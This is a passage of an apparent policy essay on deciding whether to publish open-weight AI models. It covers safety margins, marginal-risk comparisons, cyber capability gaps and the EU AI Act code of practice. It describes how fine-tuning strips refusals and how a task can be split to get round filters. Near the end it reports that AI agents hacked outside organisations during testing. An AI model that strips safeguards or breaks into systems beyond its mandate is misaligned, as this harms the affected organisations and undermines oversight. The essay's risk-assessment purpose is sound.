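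A release crosses the threshold when the environment, threat sources and capability together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a society that screens DNA orders well but not in one that doesn't.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of released capability than a hosted one, because a hosted model's filters and monitoring remove some of the risk. They leave open how much lower. They also think developers may be able to raise the thresholds again if the wider community gets better at finding and countering threats.

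They add that estimates of the risk left after safeguards are less certain for open weights, partly because tests of those safeguards can be misleading. They say developers should report this wider uncertainty. Under the release rule, a developer would then compare the threshold with a cautious estimate instead of the central one. The developer should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training, tools or the form of release, so that it doesn't rely on a margin calculated for a different model.

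### Where a fixed margin can go wrong

A benchmark score doesn't measure risk. A rise from 50% to 60% may make no difference to an attacker, while a smaller rise on the one step that was blocking the attack could matter a great deal. Effective compute doesn't measure risk either, since doubling it doesn't make a model twice as dangerous.

A developer could state the threshold as a risk. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* tentatively suggests using the yearly probability of harm before any safeguards, with the threshold for Anthropic's third level set 100 times lower than for its fourth. If the fourth level began at 0.01% a year, the third would begin at 0.0001%. A yearly probability suits the decision better, but it's very hard to estimate one this small for an event that has never happened. Raman and colleagues accept that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend using several measures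 together.

A reasonable compromise is to define the threshold by what someone could accomplish with the model, and use effective computation only to estimate how far the model is from that threshold. The estimate still depends on ability improving fairly smoothly. A margin that looked wide can disappear if a small improvement lets the model complete the last missing step of an attack.

A developer can also mistakenly count the same improvement twice. Suppose that better prompting alone improves the model in the worked example by a factor of 2, and fine-tuning alone improves it by a factor of 4. Multiplying them gives 8 and leaves a margin of 2.5. But the two methods may partly bring out the same ability, so the developer might measure a gain of only 5 from using both. The margin would then be 4 and last about 15 months instead of 10. It is better to test the whole combination and correct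 only for what that test may have missed.

Lower thresholds can cause double counting too. Tse and colleagues would lower the threshold for a model as released, partly because more people can modify it. They also want developers to judge capability by what the model could do after modification. A developer that did both in full would count the effect of modification twice. It could still justify a somewhat lower threshold for the fine-tuned model, because nobody can monitor or recall published weights.

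A wide margin can also block harmless models, and their users then lose the privacy, research and local uses that open weights allow. The right width depends partly on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If H is the cost of publishing a model that later crosses the threshold and B is the cost of withholding one that wouldn't have, the developer should publish only if the chance of crossing is below

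B / (B + H)

If the first mistake is 50 times as bad as the second, the highest acceptable chance of making it is about 2%. With the uncertainties in the worked example, the developer would then need a threshold at about 140 times the model's effective computation to cover just one year. If the first mistake is only 5 times as bad, the acceptable chance is about 17%, and a threshold at about 38 times would be enough. These ratios are invented, but any choice of margin implies some view of how bad each mistake is. A developer that waits can still publish later, which is a reason to put B well below H, although a long delay has real drawbacks.

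Better evidence can justify a narrower margin. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test triggered more than a factor of 6 too early and the model was clearly not close to the next level, Anthropic could write new tests and continue training. Raman and colleagues also want conservative thresholds to stay open to change after rigorous assessment. However, developers have the strongest incentive to decide that a test was too cautious just after their model has failed it, so they should decide in advance what evidence would justify a change.

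Finally, when a developer relies on holistic judgement, its safety margin can fall to zero and outsiders might never notice. Tse and colleagues prefer to judge their four dimensions together instead of setting a test for each, because the danger from a capability depends on who can use it and how well society can defend itself. That is reasonable, but it lets a developer offset a rise in capability by taking a more hopeful view of society's defences. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI has left a margin, because its thresholds for High are unpublished.

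Publishing a number doesn't solve this by itself. Anthropic had a published buffer of 6 for a year, and its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish it. But because Anthropic had committed to a number, it could identify the shortfall and report it. A developer that prefers a holistic judgement can still publish estimates of how far the model is from the threshold, how long that distance will last and how likely those estimates are to be wrong. Anthropic's 2024 revision did part of this by requiring informal estimates of how further research would affect results. A developer should also be able to name a test result that would have stopped the release, because if it can't, it probably has no margin.

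## Comparing the model with those already available

A developer can defend a release without showing any safety margin, by arguing that the model adds little to what people can already do. The risk that a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought researchers disagreed about open models partly because they were answering different parts of the question. For example, a researcher might show that an open model gives accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, without checking whether the same information is on the internet.

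Under Kapoor and colleagues' method, an analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risks and defences that exist without open models, and looks for evidence of what open models add. The analyst then considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

The method doesn't always favour release. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and easily get around its safeguards. Their judgement about software flaws assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools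 and the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved.

### What the argument assumes

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on this kind of comparison. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little about an open-weight model after release. Thinking Machines asked whether publishing Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

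1. A developer should judge a release by the harm it adds, compared with what would happen otherwise.
2. People who want to do harm can already get a comparable model and use it without effective safeguards.
3. After modification, the new model would help them no more than the comparable one would after the same effort.
4. The new model is no easier or cheaper to misuse.
5. Publishing it doesn't make more dangerous releases more likely later.

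If all five are true, the release adds little risk, however capable the model is.

Showing that people can already get a comparable model is easiest when that model is open-weight, because nobody can take back the copies. A hosted model is a weaker comparison, since its developer can filter requests and ban users. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, because their safeguards often fail.

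Ease of use needs separate evidence. Thinking Machines says it is "important but not sufficient" that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities available. It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, customisability or handling of images and sound could make harmful capabilities easier to use. It concluded that they wouldn't meaningfully do so, because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous fields. Wallace and colleagues compared models only by test scores, and acknowledge that models may also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make things up.

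Even convincing evidence that the marginal risk is small isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their method is an incomplete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the risk or account for the downsides of withholding a model. It also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### When rival models improve too

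People will improve the new model after release, but they will also improve its open-weight rivals. Suppose the new model has capability N, the best rival has capability R, and the same methods add b to both. The difference between them is then

(N + b) − (R + b) = N − R

A developer that compares its model with those already available may seem to need no allowance for later enhancement, because the other models would gain as much. A developer that compares its model with a capability threshold does need one, because the threshold stays fixed while the model improves.

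In this invented example, the threshold is a score of 60.

| Gain after release | New model | Best rival | Difference | At or above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 49 | 3 | Neither |
| 5 points each | 57 | 54 | 3 | Neither |
| 10 points each | 62 | 59 | 3 | New model only |
| 15 points each | 67 | 64 | 3 | Both |
| 10 for the new model, 4 for the rival | 62 | 53 | 9 | New model only |
| 4 for the new model, 10 for the rival | 56 | 59 | −3 | Neither |

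The new model leads by 3 points in each of the first four rows, but the consequences of releasing it differ from row to row. If both models gain 5 points, neither becomes dangerous. If both gain 15, withholding the new model would do little to prevent harm, because people could get the dangerous capability from the rival. If both gain 10, only the new model crosses the threshold, so publishing it makes the capability available. A small lead in capability can therefore mean a large marginal risk, and the developer can't tell whether it does without estimating the enhancement allowance.

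The last two rows show what happens when the gains are unequal. Unequal gains are likely in practice, because a model that its developer has already trained heavily tends to gain less from small changes, and a popular model may attract more people who want to modify it.

Capability gains after release are especially unlikely to cancel out when an open-weight model is compared with a hosted one. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, but outsiders can freely retrain only gpt-oss. OpenAI can also tighten o3's safeguards or withdraw it. An open-weight model that only matches a hosted one on release day could be far more useful to an attacker a year later.

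### Whether the comparison is fair

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with largely unmodified open-weight rivals, which overstates what gpt-oss added. Suppose a fine-tuned new model scores 52 and an unmodified rival scores 49, a lead of 3 points for the new model. If the same fine-tuning would raise the rival to 53, the new model would trail by 1 point when both are fine-tuned.

Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this imbalance. They tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much a browser or extra training could add to a rival. They also compared the original gpt-oss, without a browser, with the other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival scored about as well.

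A comparison can also understate the marginal risk if the developer tests its own model less aggressively than rival models were tested. This could easily happen with gpt-oss, because OpenAI published scores for the fine-tuned versions. A later developer could compare its own unmodified model with those scores, find no difference, and release a model that would score much higher than gpt-oss after the same training.

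Refusals can have the same effect if the new model refuses more test questions than its rivals.

The choice of hosted model can also hide risk. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, which the public can't use, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version or by splitting a harmful task into harmless questions. If tricking the public version is harder than they assumed, attackers had less help before the release than the comparison implies, and gpt-oss added more help than it implies.

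A weak test can make two different models look alike. Without published scores for Inkling, outsiders can't judge how large a difference Thinking Machines' tests could have missed. If Inkling would gain more than its rivals from training in dangerous fields, the comparison understates its marginal risk.

### How small increases add up

The most serious objection is that a series of releases can cross the threshold even if each is only slightly better than the one before. Suppose the best available model scores 49, the threshold is again 60, and developers may publish anything that beats the best available model by no more than 3 points. Four releases could then score 52, 55, 58 and 61, and the last would cross the threshold. If people can add 10 points to any of these models after release, the first would already cross it, at 62.

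In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, since otherwise a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any clear jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning.

The problem arises because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, as Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking did for gpt-oss. Two developers preparing similar models could wait for each other, and whichever released second could say it had added nothing to what was already available.

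One reply is that withholding a single model achieves little, because another developer will soon publish something similar. This is a fair defence for a developer that follows others, but a weaker one for the developer in the lead. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it still had the highest general score of any open-weight model on 3 December. If Moonshot had withheld it, no open-weight model that capable would have been available for at least another month. A month isn't long, but if every leading developer delayed, the delays would add up just as the increases do.

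Another reply is that society adapts between releases. Thinking Machines points out that defenders already have to deal with models at or above Inkling's level, and Kapoor and colleagues would count new defences when assessing marginal risk. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence that measures to make society more resilient are effective against AI risks. A developer should therefore have evidence that defences have improved before relying on them to offset an increase in capability.

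Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether cumulative changes in capability have shifted the appropriate threshold for release. This would help only if the review used a fixed reference point. The four releases in the example score 3, 6, 9 and 12 points above the original model, so a reviewer who compared each with that model could see the total growing. Tse and colleagues don't specify a reference point, or whether the threshold should become stricter or looser as capability accumulates. If the threshold rises along with the models, reviewers will approve the increase they are supposed to catch. They also can't undo past releases, so they have to stop the series early enough to leave room for later improvements to the models already published.

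It is best to use both the threshold and the comparison with available models, as Wallace and colleagues suggest. As long as every available model is below the threshold even after enhancement, a developer shouldn't use a small marginal risk to excuse releasing one above it. Once equally dangerous models are freely available, the comparison becomes a much better argument for release, because withholding one more would protect few people. The EU's code of practice includes a version of this comparison in its rule for models that are "similarly safe" to existing ones.

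### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The comparison also depends on the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in hacking ability in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

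AISI gave the models 70 short tasks covering separate skills and had them attack simulated computer networks. The main simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI concluded that the open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than the four-to-seven-month gap suggests, falling short of a closed model released seven months earlier that wasn't among the best at hacking.

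Raschka measured the gap in general ability with an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the release of the open-weight model's weights.

| Open-weight model | What the tests measured | Gap at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | General ability | 71 days | Raschka |
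| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | General ability | 130 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | General ability | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General ability | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General ability | 175 days | Raschka |

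The evidence that the gap is shrinking is stronger for hacking than for general ability. In general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only a week closer to the closed models than Llama 3.1 405B had been more than two years before, and the gap varied widely in between. Other estimates of the general gap are longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at less than a year, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put it at four to eight months, after narrowing over two years. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap with the best existing models may be greater.

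A gap in months also doesn't measure the difference in capability, because a short delay can leave an open-weight model far behind when closed models improve quickly. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that its July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

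Kimi K3 has since narrowed the gap with the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards. On the same 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

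Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models first solved some of the tasks in early 2026. Kimi K3 now solves some too, but the best closed models are still more reliable.

The gap in what an attacker can actually use is smaller than the gap in ability that these tests measure, because UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

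An open-weight model can add risk without being any better than existing models if it makes the same attack much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $0.28 per task for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much.

### What a smaller gap does to the argument

The better safeguards and monitoring prevent misuse of closed models, the more attackers gain from the release of an equally capable open-weight model. A smaller capability gap seems to help the case for release, because the open-weight model then adds less to what closed models can already do, but that comparison leaves out these protections.

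A smaller gap also leaves defenders less time. AISI describes the gap as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model. Improvements made after release shorten this window. Suppose an open-weight model is four months behind at release, and outsiders quickly improve it by as much as closed models improve in two months. Defenders then have about two months instead of four. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full ability, so its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap may be slightly too high.

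The smaller gap also makes comparisons with closed models less reassuring. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 was useful because o3 was below the High threshold, but the newer ChatGPT Agent already counted as High in biology. A later open-weight model could therefore be above the threshold even if it only matches closed models from a few months earlier. Wallace and colleagues expect even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the best.

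Tse and colleagues want the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for models that match them, and lighter measures for models well below them. This focuses effort on the releases that could add most to what is already available, but it has the same weakness as the marginal-risk argument, because a model can be well below the best and still be dangerous. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the best closed models, but they also concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once given access.

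## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice require

In the cases so far, developers mostly chose their own safety margins, adversaries and points of comparison. European Union law limits that choice. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Uploading weights to a public site for people in the EU to download counts as offering the model. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers of the most capable models can comply. Under the code, safety margins must allow for improvements made after testing.

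### Which models carry the heaviest duties

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with fewer. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

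An open licence doesn't remove these duties. Developers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from preparing technical documentation and, if based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They lose both exemptions if the model has systemic risk.

A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model still isn't among the most advanced. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, which is right for open weights. But the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change as capabilities increase, so an open-weight developer that trails the best closed models by several months could argue that its model doesn't qualify, even if other people are likely to make the model more dangerous.

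The Act's presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations can also miss capable models. It probably didn't cover gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model whose developer, OpenAI, published the most thorough test of how a model could be enhanced after release. OpenAI reported 2.1 million processor hours of training. If each processor averaged 400 trillion operations a second, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. The estimate leaves out any computation spent on generating private training data, which the Commission also counts, and a model can have systemic risk under the Act without reaching the threshold.

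Distillation widens this gap because a developer that trains its model on a stronger model's output doesn't have to count the computation that went into the stronger model. The distilled model can therefore be much more capable than expected from its own counted computation.

A developer can also avoid the duties by clearly ruling out distribution and use of the model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's "provider", the Act's term for whoever is legally responsible for it. The exclusion wouldn't physically stop anyone in the EU from downloading a copy.

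### What signing the code means

The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that adds no obligations to those in the Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants, and the final version appeared in July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides that chapter into ten commitments with numbered measures.

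If a developer signs the code of practice, the Commission concentrates on whether the developer follows it, and may treat following it as a reason to reduce a fine. Signing isn't conclusive proof that the developer complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

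The first public list of signatories of the code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list, although Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Companies that didn't sign still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

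### The safety margin in Measure 4.1

Measure 4.1 requires a developer to define risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers work as capability thresholds. They must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

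The developer then uses a safety margin to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for three kinds of uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | Example in Measure 4.1 | What this means for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "capability improvements after the time of assessment" | Training, tools and run-time computation that others add |
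| How good the assessment was | "under-elicitation of model evaluations" | Ability that the tests missed |
| How well the safeguards work | "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | Removal of refusals and filters |

The wording covers every part of the enhancement allowance. It also includes the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a developer should check how accurate its past estimates were. For open weights, that would mean tracking what other people built from its earlier models.

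Measure 4.1 doesn't specify the size of the margin, its unit or how long it has to last. A buffer of a factor of 2, 6 (Anthropic's old buffer) or 20 would satisfy the wording if it was appropriate.

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they will "soon" stop being acceptable, it must first take steps to ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable". That horizon suits a hosted model but is too short for published weights, because people go on using the copies for years. Someone could read "will remain acceptable" as covering those years, but a developer can point to "soon" and consider only the next few months.

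### Elicitation, integrations and run-time computation

Appendix 3.2 requires developers to draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and more computation at run time. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenarios they have written. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as enhancing a model so that evaluators can measure the abilities it can likely attain.

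For open weights, this is a strong argument for adversarial fine-tuning, because a developer that only prompts the model hasn't matched a likely misuser who can train it. It is less clear whether the developer can stop at removing refusals, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, or must also train the model in the dangerous field, as OpenAI did. The definition favours also training in the dangerous field, because an expert team could attain the ability this adds. But fine-tuning appears only as an example, and no measure sets a training budget.

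The result also depends on which malicious user the developer describes. A developer could assume in its scenarios, as Meta did for Code World Model, that this user isn't an expert in language models, and then match only a weak adversary. A scenario for open weights would have to include an expert who modifies the model and publishes the modified version.

The chapter requires developers to protect their weights from theft by a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Developers don't have to assume the same group in capability tests, but it is close to the adversary with a seven-figure dollar budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. A developer that plans to keep such a group away from its weights could hardly call the group unforeseeable after releasing those weights to everyone.

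Tests also have to reflect how people will use the model. Recital (b), one of the chapter's opening principles, extends the assessment to other software that people may build the model into and to "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them. Appendix 3.2 adds integrations that the developer plans, or that it knows people already use with similar models. So if similar models already run inside coding agents, the developer of an open-weight programming model can't test it only in a chat window.

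### Safeguards that suit the release

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Filters and refusal training alone can't meet that standard for published weights.

Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test safeguards in proportion to how much their case for release depends on them. Developers must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. An open-weight developer could meet this second requirement by assuming that all removable safeguards fail on the day of release and relying only on the model's limited capability or on changes that survive tampering.

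Commitment 6, which covers security against theft, applies to a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Ending the duty at publication makes sense because anyone can then download the weights without stealing them. The commitment also exempts a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This comparison does not account for the possibility that later training could improve one model more than the other.

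### What happens after release

Developers have to keep monitoring a model once it is on the market. Measure 3.5 suggests collecting user feedback, watching public forums and software repositories, and supporting outside research. These methods would help an open-weight developer find modified versions that people publish, but they wouldn't reveal what someone does with a private copy.

The same measure requires the developer to give suitable outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model it offers and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. For an open-weight model, publishing the weights provides the first kind of access. Helpful-only access could let outsiders repeat some of the developer's own tests, which is hard to do with a published model that still refuses requests.

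Under the glossary, the monitoring period ends when the developer retires the model from the market. A developer that takes down its download page could therefore argue that its monitoring duty has ended, even though people still use the copies they downloaded. The wording fits hosted products better, because retiring one normally ends its use.

Before release, the developer has to write a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain why the risks are acceptable, give details of its safety margin and list foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would fail. The list of conditions could be one of the code's most useful requirements for open weights. For example, a developer might write that its case fails if anyone improves the model's biology score by 6 points. If the developer also published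 that condition, outsiders could later check whether it had been met.

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to revise its report if it has reason to believe that its case for release has weakened materially. One example is a change in capability through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Others are serious incidents with similar models, and new methods that show an earlier evaluation was inaccurate. For its most capable models, the developer also has to send an update at least every six months, unless their capabilities haven't changed or another exception applies.

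It isn't clear whether a developer must update its report when someone else changes the model. The glossary defines a model as including fine-tuned versions and versions without safeguards, and the measure doesn't limit "further post-training" to the developer's own, which supports requiring an update. But an open-weight developer could argue that it has nothing to update because its weights haven't changed since release. The Commission's guidelines also treat only the original developer's later work as part of the same model's lifecycle, and apply different rules to changes by others. Requiring updates for other people's changes is better for safety, because the developer's original report would otherwise stay in place after someone had disproved it.

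### The "similarly safe" exemption

If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, its developer can skip outside evaluation and the six-monthly updates, and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. Appendix 2 sets three main conditions. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher on relevant simple benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And it must have no known differences, such as weaker safeguards, that would foreseeably raise the risk.

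This is a stricter version of the marginal-risk argument. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The developer must also have a good understanding of how the reference model works, which it has for its own models but may not be able to get from a rival's weights alone.

It would be hard for an open-weight model to qualify by comparison with a hosted one. The code lists release strategy and ease of removing safeguards among the sources of systemic risk, so equal scores don't make the two models equally safe. An open-weight model could more plausibly qualify by comparison with another open-weight model, but the simple benchmarks may miss how much each would gain from further training.

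The rule on minor increases also carries some risk that small increases will add up. The text doesn't clearly prevent a developer from using one similarly safe model as the reference for the next. It requires a wide enough safety margin in the comparison, and a model stops being a valid reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. For an open-weight model, that work would come too late to inform the release.

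### An imagined release under the code

Suppose a company that has signed the code plans to train an open-weight model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The company and its test scores are invented.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training the model will take more than 10²⁵ operations, usually before training starts. It must then approve a safety framework, including its tiers, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The company sets one tier at a score of 60 on a test of how much the model helps with biological weapons.

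The company then writes its risk scenarios, one of which describes an expert team that spends $1 million training the model for biology and publishes the result. The model scores 5 as released because it refuses most questions, 47 once the company removes the refusals, and 54 with biology training and a web browser. Under Appendix 3.2, the company should use 54, because the team in the scenario could reach it. If the company had described only a novice who writes prompts, it could have defended a much lower figure.

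The company now has a margin of 6 points. It expects new methods to add 2 points a year, so the margin would last three years. The company decides whether three years is long enough. It can't use refusals to justify a smaller margin, because in the scenario the expert team has already removed them.

Independent evaluators also test the model, unless the company can't find qualified ones. Appendix 3.4 suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. The company sends the report to the AI Office by release day. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version with the reasons for release and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The Office might therefore see the full test results only after the weights are public. The code doesn't require the company to wait for approval before releasing the model.

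When the company publishes the weights, its duty to protect them from theft ends. Eighteen months later, another group publishes a version that scores 61. If Measure 7.6 covers changes made by others, the company has to update its report and repeat the assessment. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the options in Measure 4.2 include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, but none of these would affect the version that scores 61.

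Whether the company broke the code depends on whether its margin and its forecast of 2 points a year were appropriate on release day. The code gives the AI Office no figure to compare them with.

| Matter | Number in the code | What the developer decides | What open release changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin, Measure 4.1 | None | Its size, unit and duration | The developer can't restrict the copies if the margin proves too small |
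| Elicitation, Appendices 3.2 and 3.4 | 20 business days, as a guide for most evaluations | The misuser's skill, data and budget | The misuser can retrain the model |
| Safeguards, Measure 5.1 | None | Which safeguards to use and how robust they must be | Users can remove most of them |
| Monitoring, Measure 3.5 | None for how often to look | Which methods to use | The developer can't see private copies |
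| Report updates, Measure 7.6 | At least every six months for the most capable models | Whether a change is material | An update doesn't alter the copies |
| Withdrawal or recall, Measure 4.2 | None | Which step to take | Recall doesn't reach the copies |

### When a modifier becomes responsible

The Act can pass some responsibility to people who modify a model. In principle, the European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines set an indicative threshold for this at modifications that use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

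If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one presumably does too, and the modifier then has to notify the Commission and meet the full set of safety duties. The guidelines justify this on the grounds that the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" from such large modifications. This suggests, though it doesn't quite establish, that the original developer is responsible for foreseeing the change in risk from smaller ones. If so, the one-third mark limits how much further training the enhancement allowance has to cover.

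Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5 used about three times the base model's computation, which would be far above the one-third threshold. METR's imagined biology start-up might or might not reach it. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the training computation is 700,000 processor hours, or about $1.4 million at $2 an hour, so a modifier would stay below the threshold if it spent $1 million but exceed it at $2 million. Even above the threshold, the heavier duties would apply only if the resulting model had systemic risk.

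If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly the total estimated above for training gpt-oss-120b.

Most modifications that matter for safety fall far below the one-third compute threshold. These include removing refusals, the brief fine-tuning behind s1, and most tools and scaffolding. Distillation can also stay below it, because the stronger model's computation doesn't count.

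The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a series of changes. If one group retrains a model with 30% of its original computation and another group adds 30% more, each might stay below the one-third threshold, although together they have added 60%. Someone who posts a modified model as a hobby may not count as a provider, because the Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free.

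Computation is a defensible measure because people can estimate it before they start, and a rule that covered every small fine-tune would burden thousands of harmless projects. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission presents the rule as a way to let most developers build on existing models, and says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines leave room for the Commission to change its approach, but under the current rule the original developer is responsible for nearly all enhancements that use little computation and has to allow for them before release.

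### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension does not cover gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025.

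The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), this package postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Outside evaluation and monitoring matter directly for open-weight models.

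The publicly reported cases concern a different problem from capability added after release. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked into outside organisations. Lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and that the incidents happened during testing, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). That defence would be much weaker for published weights, since publication puts the model on the market.

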